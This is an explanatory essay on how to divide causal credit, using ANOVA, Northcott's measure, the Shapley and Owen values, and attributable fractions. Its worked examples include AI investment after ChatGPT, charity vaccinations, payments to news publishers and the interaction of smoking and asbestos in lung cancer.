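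Even weak connections matter when there are many causes. Suppose each of the hundred causes moved investment by $10 billion, and every pair had a correlation of 0.1, on a scale where 1 means that they always move together. The standard deviation of investment would then be about $330 billion. If it is actually $100 billion, each cause can move investment by only about $3 billion. Christiano's first objection therefore has some merit after all, since the causes he listed were surely connected. For example, Google's leaders reacted to ChatGPT, and Microsoft was more willing to fund OpenAI when its products did well.

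The covariance also doesn't belong to any single cause. If a successful chatbot tends to coincide with a bold decision at Google, this correlation makes investment vary more, but nothing in the formula justifies assigning the extra variance to either one.

Habryka had noticed a related difficulty with computer chips. He was willing to credit better chips with a quarter of the variation that depended on products, but said that this share and ChatGPT's were not meant to add up to 100 per cent, because the chips had helped to produce ChatGPT. He did think that the chips' and RLHF's shares of ChatGPT's impact should total no more than 100 per cent, with at least half going to RLHF. But that assumes their effects are additive, whereas RLHF improves an already trained model and would have had little to improve without the chips.

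Christiano's correction also assumes that causes do not interact. Yet he said ChatGPT spread because OpenAI had both trained it to hold conversations and made it easy for anyone to use. If neither change would have achieved much alone, we cannot assign each a separate effect and add the two.

### How the analysis of variance works

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) is the standard statistical method for dividing up variation, and it allows for interaction. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott, 2006) illustrates the method with an invented farmer who grows three strains of corn with three fertilisers. The table gives the average plant height in centimetres.

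| Fertiliser | Expensive strain | Normal strain | Cheap strain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGro | 145 | 140 | 135 | 140 |
| FastGro | 115 | 110 | 105 | 110 |
| Green | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Average | 115 | 110 | 105 | 110 |

Changing the strain changes the height by at most 10 centimetres, while changing the fertiliser changes it by up to 60. ANOVA turns this into numbers by squaring each average's distance from the overall average of 110, adding up the squares and multiplying by three, because each average covers three cells:

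- Strain: 3 × (5² + 0² + 5²) = 150
- Fertiliser: 3 × (30² + 0² + 30²) = 5,400

The total is 5,550, so fertiliser "explains" 97 per cent of the variation in height and strain explains 3 per cent.

Lewontin, who thought it absurd to compare bricks with mortar, attacked the use of this method to compare genes with environments. He wrote its basic equation as

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Here Y is the height of one plant and μ is the average height of all the plants. G is the average for plants with the same genes, E is the average for plants in the same environment, GE is the interaction and e is the remainder. For a plant of the Expensive strain grown with SuperGro, the equation is 35 = 5 + 30, with no interaction or remainder.

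The equation therefore divides the 35 centimetres by which this plant exceeds the average, and leaves the other 110 undivided. Lewontin complained that scientists who could not say how much of a plant's height was due to its genes had, almost without noticing, asked about differences from the average instead.

### When ideas explain almost nothing or almost everything

Lewontin's main argument was that a cause's share of the variance depends on how much the other causes vary. The same problem arises with ideas and institutions. Suppose an AI company runs a safety test ten times a year if it knows about the test and its managers are receptive to it, and otherwise never runs it.

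| | Unreceptive managers | Receptive managers |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the idea | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the idea | 0 | 10 |

Now suppose there are 200 companies and half of them know the idea. Receptive managers are equally common in both halves. If 95 per cent of companies have receptive managers, those that know the idea run 9.5 tests on average and the others run none. Each group's average is 4.75 away from the overall average of 4.75, so the variance due to ideas is 4.75², or about 22.6. The total variance is about 24.9, so ideas account for about 90 per cent of it.

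If only 5 per cent of companies have receptive managers, companies that know the idea run an average of half a test. The variance due to ideas is then 0.25², or about 0.06, out of a total of 2.44, which is less than 3 per cent.

| Companies with receptive managers | Ideas | Institutions | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 49% | 49% |
| 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 95% | 90% | 5% | 5% |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.) In every row, the idea adds ten tests at a company with receptive managers and none elsewhere. Only the number of receptive companies changes. A researcher who did the statistics perfectly would find that ideas hardly matter if they studied the industry when such companies were rare, and that ideas matter more than anything else if they studied it when such companies were common.

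The interaction column is also misleading. All ten tests depend on both the idea and receptive managers, but interaction explains only 5 per cent of the variance in the last row. Lewontin warned against treating such a low figure as evidence that causes are additive. In data on fruit flies, he found that the genetic types that survived best at one temperature often did worse than other types at a different temperature, which a study at a single temperature would miss.

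Lewontin also showed that a cause's share of the variance is not the amount of variation that would disappear if the cause stopped varying. With half the companies receptive, the total variance is 18.75. If every company became receptive, institutions would no longer vary, but the total variance would rise to 25 because every company that knew the idea would act on it.

These mistakes matter for policy. Genes can explain all of the variation in a trait that a simple change of environment would transform. Otherwise, Lewontin wrote, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable. He was responding partly to the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who had argued that better schooling could do little to reduce the gaps in IQ scores because genetic differences explained most of the variation. Similarly, even if ideas explain 90 per cent of the differences between companies, a law requiring the tests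 could still have a large effect.

ANOVA can also attribute one cause's effect to another. Lewontin imagines a society where genes affect skin colour and employers discriminate by skin colour. Economic success would appear partly heritable in the analysis, even though discrimination by employers kept people poor.

Lewontin accepted an exception for additive causes. Each additive cause has the same effect whatever the others are doing, so an effect measured in one population holds in another. But the percentage of variance each cause explains can still change. Suppose that knowing the idea always adds five tests and having receptive managers always adds five. If half the companies know the idea and half have receptive managers, each cause explains half of the variance. If half still know the idea but 95 per cent have receptive managers, knowing the idea explains 84 per cent of the variance,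 although it still adds five tests.

### What Jane's genes contributed, and what difference they made

Elliott Sober discussed these problems in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), where he distinguished between what a cause contributed to an outcome and what difference it made. He later compared removing causes with adding them.

For some causes the two amounts are the same. In one of Sober's examples, gravity and electricity both act on a particle. If gravity contributes 6 units of the particle's acceleration and electricity contributes 4, the acceleration would be 6 units lower without gravity. We can work this out from the forces on that particle alone.

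Jane could not have grown without genes or without food, so no particular number of inches came from either. We can still ask what difference her genes made by comparing her height with that of people who have other genes, or with the height she would have reached if she had other genes herself. The answer depends on the comparison as well as on Jane. Sober, quoted by Northcott, wrote that "even if causality is local, the magnitude of causality need not be".

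Investment in AI looks more like the particle than like Jane, because we can count the dollars each investor contributed. If Microsoft puts in $10 billion and Google puts in $20 billion, their contributions add up to $30 billion whatever their reasons were. But ChatGPT, the transformer and the decisions of Google's leaders affected investment by changing how much other people spent, and the differences they made need not add up to the total.

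### Northcott's alternative to ANOVA

Northcott measures a cause's strength in history as the outcome with the cause minus the outcome with a stated alternative, and he thinks the same formula can cover both the particle and Jane. For the 145-centimetre corn plant, the alternative to its genes could be no genes, and the alternative to its environment could be outer space. Either would reduce its height to zero, so genes and environment each have a strength of 145 centimetres, even though removing both would also reduce its height by only 145 centimetres.

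A farmer would compare each option with more realistic alternatives. A plant grows 45 centimetres taller with SuperGro than the average with the other two fertilisers, whereas the Expensive strain grows only 7.5 centimetres taller than the average of the other two strains. Environment matters more than genes in this comparison, although they mattered equally in the previous one. The farmer can use these figures to decide what to buy, but none of them is a share of the 145 centimetres.

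Northcott argues that using ANOVA to answer such questions can lead to bad advice. In his example, a farmer with an old greenhouse and an old strain of plant can afford to replace only one. The numbers are yields per plant.

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old strain | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

She should buy the new strain, which would raise her yield from 4 to 8, while the greenhouse would raise it only to 6. But both strains have an average yield of 5, so in an ANOVA the strain explains none of the variation and the greenhouse explains some. This happens because the averages include the 2 in the bottom right, which is the yield with both improvements, even though she cannot afford both.

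A competent statistician would not recommend the greenhouse, because interaction accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in this table, which is a clear reason not to rely on the averages. Northcott accepts that biologists use common sense to avoid such conclusions, but replies that a good measure of a cause's strength would not need common sense to correct it. His example still shows that even a complete and accurate table can mislead someone who uses ANOVA to choose between two changes.

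The best choice also depends on which changes are available. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, imagines a farmer who can afford either a slightly better mix of strains or a much better mix of fertilisers. The strains would add 2.5 units to the average plant height and the fertilisers 7.5. If the improvement in strains were bigger and the one in fertilisers smaller, the gains could be 5 and 3 units instead. ANOVA ranks fertiliser first in both cases because it measures only the variation already in the field. Northcott allows that studying variance is right for someone who cares about variance, such as a supplier whose customer wants plants of equal height.

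### What can we compare one history with?

Farmers can compare thousands of plants, but there is only one history of AI to study. Habryka based his estimate on how much investment varies from year to year. ChatGPT became available in 2022 and stayed available, so comparing years cannot separate its effect from those of GPT-4, interest rates or anything else that changed at about the same time. Comparing companies does not work either, because they all found out about ChatGPT within days.

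Christiano said he often found Habryka's views about causes implausible for other technologies too, because he thought fundamentals mattered more and Habryka thought more depended on chance. Historians could test this disagreement by checking how often a single product has changed the course of investment in an industry. That would show whether effects like the one Habryka proposed are common, but not whether ChatGPT had such an effect.

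We could also imagine many versions of 2023 and ask how much investment varies among them. Northcott considers a similar proposal for single plants, which he attributes to Sober, and rejects it, again because irrelevant possibilities affect the averages. For AI we would also have to decide how likely each version was, and that depends on when we ask. In 2019 nobody could have been confident that OpenAI would release a popular chatbot in 2022, but on the evening before the release its staff could be almost certain that a chatbot was coming. ChatGPT's share of the variance would be much smaller on the second date, even if its effect on investment was the same.

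Northcott's formula avoids this problem because it needs only one alternative. Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks also uses one, a world in which OpenAI did not release ChatGPT. But we still have to say what happens next in that world. Christiano thought that people had underestimated language models and would have realized this eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement, ChatGPT brought the extra investment forward by those few months. If no chatbot had caught the public's attention for years, the difference could be much larger than $10 billion.

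The most useful evidence would be the 2023 budgets that Google and Microsoft had drawn up by November 2022, which would show how much they intended to spend before they knew how popular ChatGPT would be. Any later increase would reflect the combined effect of ChatGPT and everything else they had not planned for, including GPT-4. Records of why each company changed its budget could help separate these causes, unless it took several of them together to persuade managers to approve the increase.

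## Charity vaccinations and hiring: credit by the Shapley value

The Shapley value always divides an outcome into parts that add up to the whole, which shares of variance and counterfactual contributions don't reliably do. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players gain by working together. In 2019 Sempere proposed that charities judge their impact by it instead of by counterfactual contributions, and readers have argued about the idea in several long discussions since.

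### Averaging over every order

Sempere imagines a small Indian state with 10 million inhabitants. The government spends $60 million on vaccinations and reaches 30 per cent of the population. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and the figure rises to 35 per cent. The government alone would have vaccinated 3 million people and the charity alone nobody, but together they vaccinate 3.5 million.

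The Shapley value credits each party with the average of what it adds over both possible orders. If the government goes first, it adds 3 million vaccinations and the charity adds 500,000. If the charity goes first, it adds none and the government adds 3.5 million. The averages are 3.25 million for the government and 250,000 for the charity, regardless of who actually went first. If we instead credited each party with what it added in the actual order, the charity would get all of the extra 500,000 because it came second, but the government would get them if the charity had been ready to send reminders before there were any clinics.

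Three causes can be added in six different orders. In the made-up safety-test example, the outcome was 0 for ideas alone, 10 for people alone, 10 for institutions alone, 30 for ideas with people, 20 for ideas with institutions, 40 for people with institutions, and 100 for all three. The table shows how much each cause adds to the outcome when it joins.

| Order of arrival | Ideas add | People add | Institutions add |
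|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas, people, institutions | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Ideas, institutions, people | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| People, ideas, institutions | 20 | 10 | 70 |
| People, institutions, ideas | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Institutions, ideas, people | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Institutions, people, ideas | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 25 | 40 | 35 |

Every row sums to 100, because each order starts with nothing and ends with all three channels. The averages therefore sum to 100 too.

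The general formula for the Shapley value of a cause i is

φ(i) = Σ w(S) × [v(S and i) − v(S)], with w(S) = s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

The sum covers every group S that leaves out i, including the empty one. There are n causes, s of them in S, and n! is the number of orders in which the n causes can arrive. The weight w(S) is the fraction of those orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three channels, the weight is 1/3 when i arrives first, 1/3 when it arrives last, and 1/6 for each of the two cases in which it arrives second. For ideas, the sum is (0 × 1/3) + (20 × 1/6) + (10 × 1/6) + (60 × 1/3) = 25.

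We can get the same answer from the interactions, because the Shapley value divides each one equally among the causes that produce it. Ideas get half of the 20 points from their interaction with people, half of the 10 from their interaction with institutions, and a third of the 30 that need all three channels, for a total of 25 again.

Calculating Shapley values takes far more information than calculating counterfactual contributions. To measure the loss from removing each of the six conditions behind OpenAI's founding, we need to know the actual outcome and six hypothetical ones. The Shapley value requires the outcomes of all 64 combinations of those conditions, only one of which actually occurred. Sempere's online calculator does the arithmetic, but the user still has to estimate, for example, what a lab with Musk's money and Sutskever but no organisers would have achieved.

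### The four axioms

Shapley's argument for the rule was that it is the only one to meet four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole outcome.
- Symmetry: two causes that always add the same amount get the same credit.
- Null player: a cause that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if we add two value functions together, each cause's credit in the combined one is the sum of its credits in the separate ones.

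Linearity is about adding games, where a "game" is a value function. If we have one table for safety tests in Britain and another for tests in the United States, linearity requires that we get the same answer whether we work out credit for each country and add the results, or add the tables row by row and work out credit once. Sempere describes linearity as indifference to who comes first, but that indifference comes from symmetry. Suppose we give up symmetry, keep the other three axioms, and require that a cause which never does harm never gets negative credit. According to a theorem by the economist Robert Weber, cited in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), the remaining methods all average over orders, but they can weight the orders in any way. One of them puts all the weight on the first row of the table of orders, giving ideas 0, people 30 and institutions 70, which might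 suit causes that come in a fixed order.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a short proof that only one rule meets all four axioms. It starts with the simplest kind of game, in which the outcome is 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. Anyone outside the group is a null player and gets nothing. The members are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to 1. Any value function is a sum of such games, each multiplied by some number. The safety-test table, for example, is 10 times the game for people alone, plus 10 times the one for institutions alone, plus 20 times the one for ideas and people, and so on. By linearity, we can multiply each player's shares by the same numbers and add them up, as in the calculation with interactions above.

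The null-player axiom can't be derived from the other three, though Sempere says it could be. Dividing credit for every outcome equally among everyone listed satisfies those three, but gives a bystander as much credit as anyone else.

### Giving up linearity

Efficiency and symmetry are easy to defend when somebody has a fixed sum to pay out, but linearity is harder to justify. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) proposes a way to pay the creators whose work an AI system uses. It replaces the Shapley value with a method that keeps every axiom except linearity. A division is in the "core" if no group of creators gets less than it could have earned on its own, so no group has a reason to leave. The "least core" contains the divisions that come closest to meeting this condition when none fully meets it.

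Many divisions may qualify, so an "egalitarian" version picks the most equal of them. In the safety-test table, this gives each channel a third of the credit. Any two channels then get 67 points between them, while the best pair could achieve only 40 without the third, so no pair would do better alone. Ideas get 33 points by this method and 25 by the Shapley value. Both methods use the same table and satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, so whether ideas deserve a third of the credit or a quarter depends on whether we accept linearity.

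Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to reject it in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*. They want to rank players so that adding them in that order produces high values as early as possible. They constructed two games with the same four players where the ranking by Shapley value is the best possible in each game, but the worst possible when the two games are added together. They found the numbers by random search and say there are many such examples.

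This is a good objection to using Shapley values to choose players, which is what Li and colleagues are interested in. They also give up efficiency, since a ranking does not need shares that add up. The objection matters less to a prize committee, because a nonlinear rule might give a researcher one total if the committee judged ten projects separately and another if it judged them together. Researchers would then have to argue about what counts as a project. This is a practical argument for linearity that does not depend on how the causes worked.

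*It Pays to Brag?* (2026) extends Shapley's theorem to cases where the group could have done something else. The four axioms still allow only one rule, the Shapley value for what the group actually did, so the alternatives do not affect anyone's credit. Without the linearity axiom, other rules are possible. The paper compares one kind to scientific citations, which acknowledge earlier work without giving it a numerical weight.

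### Seven applicants for one job

In another of Sempere's examples, a charity creates a job and seven qualified people apply, none of whom has anything else useful to do. Whoever gets the job will do 100 units of good. The charity's counterfactual contribution is 100, because the job wouldn't exist without it. Each applicant's is zero, because another applicant would have taken the job.

The Shapley value credits each party with what it adds, on average, when the organisation and n interchangeable applicants arrive in a random order. The 100 units of good appear once the organisation and at least one applicant are there. If the organisation arrives first, the next applicant adds all 100 units. In every other order, the organisation adds them. The organisation has a 1 in n + 1 chance of arriving first, so its share is n/(n + 1), and the applicants divide the rest equally.

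| Applicants | Organisation's share | Each applicant's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 75% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 85.7% | 2.4% |
| 7 | 87.5% | 1.8% |

(The post gives the organisation 85.7 per cent with seven applicants, but that is the figure for six.) It is reasonable that the organisation's share grows with the number of applicants, because each of them becomes easier to replace. But each of the six people who did not get the job receives as much credit as the person who did the job.

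The Shapley value likewise gives credit to any backup, even one that does nothing. In one of Sempere's cases, the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on mosquito nets. Otherwise, Britain's aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets, money it has no other use for. The department spends nothing, but its Shapley value is $250,000 worth of nets. By the same calculation, a rival lab that could have developed RLHF would get half the credit for it, even though the lab did none of the work and was not a cause of the method reaching the public.

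This happens because the value function lists what each party could have done, and a backup could have done a lot. If it listed only what people actually did, the six unsuccessful applicants would be null players, and the organisation and the person it hired would get half each. Both versions are accurate, and the four axioms apply to either. An organisation deciding how much to spend on recruitment would want to know how easily it could replace someone, whereas a person writing its history would want to know who did the job.

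### Three ways to pay a publisher

When an AI system answers a question about the news, many publishers may have reported the facts it uses. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules for dividing payment among them. It proves that each rule is the Shapley value of a different value function, so the division depends on which value function is chosen.

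Suppose an answer uses two facts. Outlets A and B both reported one of them, A before B, and only B reported the other.

| What a group of outlets is worth | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| The fraction of the facts it could supply | 25% | 75% |
| The fraction of the facts it reported first | 50% | 50% |
| Everything if it could supply all the facts, otherwise nothing | 0% | 100% |

Under the first rule, outlets that reported the same fact split the payment for it equally. Under the second, the outlet that reported it first gets the whole payment. The third rule pays an outlet only if the answer needs it, so A gets nothing because B could have supplied both facts. Mobius and colleagues consider this rule the least reliable of the three, since an outlet with an exclusive fact can lose most of its income if one more outlet reports it. The rule also rewards publishers for writing things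 that are hard to match with other outlets' reporting.

They tested the rules on 1,974 search queries from June 2026 about the war between Iran and the United States. On average, 22 publishers carried each fact that the answers cited. Established outlets with large newsrooms received 42 per cent of the money when everyone who carried a fact shared equally, and 46 to 50 per cent when it went to whoever published first. The second figure is a range because only a third of those outlets' articles had an exact publication time. When the researchers considered only the articles retrieved for each query, 86 per cent of the facts seemed to have a single source, and the three rules gave almost identical results.

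Someone who studies a success in AI safety faces both problems. A historian who reads only OpenAI's account of RLHF will find a single source for it, and every rule will give OpenAI all the credit. Once the historian learns what other labs were able to do, the rules give different answers. Choosing among them means deciding whether to reward a lab for doing the work first, for being able to do it, or for being the only one that could.

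### One government or ten

The Shapley value also depends on who counts as a separate cause. Sempere points out that "the government" in the vaccination example consists of a health ministry, a finance ministry, a state council and so on. Suppose there are ten of these bodies, each spends $6 million, and no one gets vaccinated unless all ten do their part. The 500,000 extra vaccinations then depend on eleven parties instead of two, so the charity's credit falls from 250,000 vaccinations to about 45,000. Each government body gets credit for about 345,000.

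The charity's cost per vaccination, measured by its Shapley value, rises from $0.40 to $2.20, even though it has sent the same reminders to the same people. The government's falls slightly, from about $18.50 to about $17.40. Sempere found it encouraging that the charity still looked more cost-effective. But with 85 government bodies it would look less cost-effective than the government, and the post mentions sub-agencies and sub-subagencies. The charity's counterfactual cost is $0.20 per extra vaccination however many government bodies there are.

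The three-channel table has the same weakness. Suppose the people channel consists of two campaigners, Priya and Paul, who achieve nothing unless both take part. Each interaction that involves people now has an extra member, and the two of them collect two shares of it. They get all 10 points that people produced alone, two thirds of the 20 they produce with ideas, two thirds of the 20 they produce with institutions, and half of the 30 that need everyone. Their joint credit is

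10 + 13.3 + 13.3 + 15 = 51.7

compared with 40 when they counted as one. Ideas fall from 25 to 19.2 and institutions from 35 to 29.2. If either campaigner would have been enough without the other, splitting them has the opposite effect, and their joint credit falls to 28.3. The campaign's effect on testing is the same in all three cases.

### The Owen value

The mathematician Guillermo Owen proposed a solution in 1977, now called the Owen value. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes how to calculate it in two steps. The groups first play a game in which each counts as one player, and each receives its Shapley value. Each group then divides its credit among its members. This gives the same result as averaging only over orders in which each group's members arrive one after another.

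If Priya and Paul form a group, they are next to each other in 12 of the 24 orders. In each of those, the pair adds what "people" added in the original table, so the pair gets 40 points, 20 each. If the ten government bodies form a group, the charity's credit returns to 250,000 and each body gets 325,000.

When members of a group are not interchangeable, their shares of its credit depend on what each could achieve with the other groups but without the rest of their own. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) describes a version of Owen's model in which members bargain on this basis. If Priya could have got some testing done with the institution but without Paul, she would get more than half of the 40.

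The Owen value has its own symmetry axioms. *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) lists one for members of the same group and another for whole groups. The method takes the groups as given, and neither axiom helps us choose them. Choosing different groups changes the result even if nobody splits a channel. The table below groups two of the three channels and leaves the third on its own.

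| Grouped together | Ideas | People | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 40 | 35 |
| People and institutions | 30 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| Ideas and people | 22.5 | 37.5 | 40 |
| Ideas and institutions | 22.5 | 45 | 32.5 |

People normally get more credit than institutions, but not if we group people with ideas. Someone might well do that for Paul Christiano, because his technique and his leadership of the team are hard to separate. A grouping sometimes has a good reason, such as a contract that treats a government as one party. No such contract exists for ideas, people and institutions, and whoever writes the history uses those three headings for convenience.

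### Do contributions have to add up?

John Halstead, who had already written about charities working together, thought that the Shapley value solved a problem that did not exist. He gave the example of a couple who have a baby after a one-night stand. If either parent had been absent, there would be no baby, so each made a difference of one baby, but nobody concludes that there must be two babies. We measure the father's difference against a world without him and the mother's against a world without her. To find the difference they made together, we have to remove both at once, which again gives one baby.

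A reader of Halstead's made the same point with an example involving one person. Someone pulls a drowning child out of a pond, calls an ambulance and gives first aid until it arrives. If the child would have died had any one of these actions been missing, each action saved a life, but the rescuer saved only one life in total.

Sempere accepted that counterfactual contributions are well defined, but objected that people use them to assign impact within groups, where they expect the individual contributions to add up to the total. This can lead to double counting. Suppose one organisation persuades a woman to give $1 million to charity and another persuades her where to give it. Each can truthfully report that it moved $1 million, and anyone who adds up the reports will believe that charities received $2 million.

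Halstead's answer is not to add them, and for most purposes he is right. A funder who wants to know what the two organisations achieved together can compare the actual world with one without either of them. She needs to divide the credit into shares only if she has a fixed amount to pay out.

Requiring the contributions to add up to the total also discards information. If OpenAI's founding needed all six conditions, each gets a sixth of the credit by the Shapley value. Each of the five warnings before the British summit gets a fifth, whether the government needed one warning, three or all five. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people independently copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it, but the first release already does all the damage. If the damage is 10 million units, each person is responsible for 1 million, the same as if it had taken all ten releases to cause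 any damage. Their counterfactual contributions differ between these cases, because persuading one person to stop prevents no damage if one release is enough, but prevents all of it if ten are needed.

### Choosing what to do next

Sempere also made the stronger claim that if everybody maximises their own Shapley value per dollar, together they will do the most good per dollar. To support this, he imagined a larger version of Alice and Bob's choice. Twenty people can either join a project worth 100 units, which needs all of them, or each do something alone worth 10. Each person's counterfactual contribution is again higher in the joint project, but their Shapley value there is only 5, so people who maximise Shapley values work alone and produce 200 units in total.

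But maximising Shapley values sometimes rewards redundant work. In Parfit's story of the hundred trapped miners, an unneeded fifth rescuer can join the other four or go elsewhere and save ten people. Her Shapley value is 20 lives if she joins, since the five are interchangeable, but only 10 if she goes elsewhere. By Sempere's rule she should join, just as she should under the equal sharing that Parfit rejected.

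A defender of the Shapley value could include her other option in the table. Suppose a group too small to lift the miners is worth 10 lives if it includes her and nothing otherwise, and any four people are worth 100. Her choice then affects only the value for all five together, which is 100 if she joins and 110 if she goes elsewhere. Her Shapley value is 26 if she joins and 28 if she goes elsewhere, so picking the higher value leads her to the right choice. But the difference of 2 is only a fifth of the 10 extra lives saved, and she could have made the same choice by comparing the totals directly.

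The Shapley value can also lead someone to do too little. Halstead imagines a project worth $1 billion that will fail unless one more person contributes $2. If she gets a billionth of the credit, her share is worth $1, less than the $2 she would pay, so she keeps her money and the world loses $1 billion. This is a mistake if the others have already paid, because her $2 would then secure the whole $1 billion. If a billion people still had to pay $2 each, the project would cost twice what it was worth, and she would be right to refuse.

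Sempere supposes that saving a life takes a donor's $5,000, a charity to spend it, researchers to find the charity and a philosopher to make it famous. The donor's Shapley value is a quarter of a life, so by this measure saving a life costs $20,000. That figure is sensible if the other three would each have to spend another $5,000 for every further life, but much too high if the research and publicity are already paid for and would serve the next donor equally well.

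The philosopher Toby Ord suggested applying the Shapley value only to people whose decisions are still "live", and treating everyone else's decisions as background. David Manheim took up the suggestion in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post arguing that effective altruists are too concerned with what their own money changes. If the four people are already on the platform, the fifth is the only live player, and a lone player's Shapley value is her counterfactual contribution. She saves no additional lives by joining them, but saves ten by leaving. Ord's suggestion works, but in this case it does so by replacing the Shapley value with a counterfactual calculation.

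Manheim's main example is the development of COVID-19 vaccines. Western regulators approved three at about the same time, from Oxford–AstraZeneca, Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna, so removing any one would have made little difference. Suppose each team had an independent 50 per cent chance of success. Each would then have a 12.5 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances add up to 37.5 per cent, although the chance of getting at least one vaccine would be 87.5 per cent. Manheim worried that funders who counted only the chance of a team being the sole success would invest too little, and might fund no vaccine at all.

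In the comments, a reader tested both methods by supposing that a vaccine is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2.

| Teams that try | Expected benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

If all three try, each team's Shapley value is a third of 7, or about 2.3. This exceeds the cost of 2, so all three go ahead, even though the third attempt adds only 1 unit of benefit. (Another commenter corrected the reader's first calculation, but the conclusion still held.) The Shapley value per dollar is therefore not a safe guide to the most good per dollar, because with interchangeable teams it is the average return, which can be well above what one more team would add.

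Counterfactual reasoning can also go wrong here. A team that expects the other two to try will stay out, because it would add only 1 unit at a cost of 2. If all three teams expect the others to try, none of them will. To get the best result, they need to agree that one or two of them will go ahead. Once they can talk to each other, they can find that result in the last column.

Manheim replied that large funders often cannot reach such agreements and cannot treat other people's plans as fixed, because they all adjust to one another year after year. He cited GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had studied whether its spending on malaria would lead other large funders to spend less. If each funder tries to get the others to pay, they may do less good together than if they cooperated. The "without" part of a counterfactual contribution therefore needs care, because it has to include how other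 people would respond.

This is not a reason to use Shapley values. When a commenter argued that they are useful for assigning credit afterwards but not for choosing what to fund, Manheim agreed that they were "the wrong tool" and edited the post. He still thought that telling people to model counterfactuals better amounted to telling them to get the right answer. That is fair, but calculating a Shapley value requires guessing how every smaller combination of funders would have done, so it does not make the problem easier.

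Rewards for past work also affect future choices, because people plan for rewards they expect. If a funder promised to pay for vaccines by Shapley value, the third team would have a reason to enter, and so would a fourth if the payment were large enough. A promise to pay every qualified applicant 1.8 per cent of the value of a job would attract people who applied only for the payment. The vaccine funder could avoid attracting extra teams by deciding in advance how many to support and using the Shapley value only to divide the money among them.

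## Smoking and asbestos: what good data settle and what they leave open

To calculate the Shapley value of a historical cause, we have to guess what would have happened under combinations of causes that never occurred. This is much less of a problem for smoking and asbestos, which both cause lung cancer, because epidemiologists have compared people exposed to neither, to only one and to both. If it is still hard to divide responsibility between the two, there must be a reason other than missing data on combinations.

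### Four risks and a large interaction

*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the following lung cancer risks from a study of men in the Norwegian county of Telemark.

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.51% |

Smoking alone adds 0.83 percentage points to the risk, and asbestos alone adds 0.55. If their effects were additive, together they would add 1.38 points. They add 4.39, so interaction accounts for 3.01 points, more than two thirds of the excess risk.

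This result depends on adding the effects. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) use slightly different figures for the same study and calculate that smoking alone multiplies the risk by 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1. If the effects multiplied, both exposures together would raise the risk about 53 times, but they raise it only 41 times. The interaction is therefore positive when we add the effects and negative when we multiply them. Any two exposures that both have an effect must interact on at least one of these scales, so saying that two causes interact means little unless we name the scale.

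The additive scale, which compares differences in risk, is the right one for deciding whom to protect. Keeping asbestos away from 10,000 smokers would prevent 356 cancers, while keeping it away from 10,000 non-smokers would prevent 55, even though asbestos multiplies non-smokers' risk by a larger factor.

The four Telemark risks may be projections rather than counts of cases, which would make them less solid than they look. In the original study, *Previous asbestos exposure and smoking habits in the county of Telemark, Norway* (1986), 21,453 men answered a questionnaire about their past. The researchers expected about 270 of them to develop lung cancer over the next ten years, including about 110 smokers who had worked with asbestos.

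Studies mostly agree that asbestos and smoking together raise lung cancer risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, but they disagree about how much more. *Synergy between asbestos and smoking on lung cancer risks* (1999) found this pattern in each of 12 studies. In Telemark, the joint effect is 3.2 times the sum of the separate effects. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, which pooled 17 studies, put the ratio at only 1.44 in studies that compared patients with healthy people and 1.11 in studies that followed groups over time. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* reports no interaction on either scale among asbestos miners and millers in Quebec. The kind of asbestos and how much people inhaled may explain some of this variation. The calculations below assume that the Telemark table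 is correct, to show what a correct table can settle.

### Why the fractions add up to 164 per cent

Of every 10,000 men who have smoked and worked with asbestos, 451 develop lung cancer. If the same men had never smoked, 67 would have developed it. Suppose that smoking never prevents lung cancer in anyone. Then those 67 are among the 451, and smoking was necessary for the other 384, or 85 per cent. By the same reasoning, asbestos was necessary for 356 of the 451, or 79 per cent. Epidemiologists call these percentages attributable fractions, and here they add up to 164 per cent.

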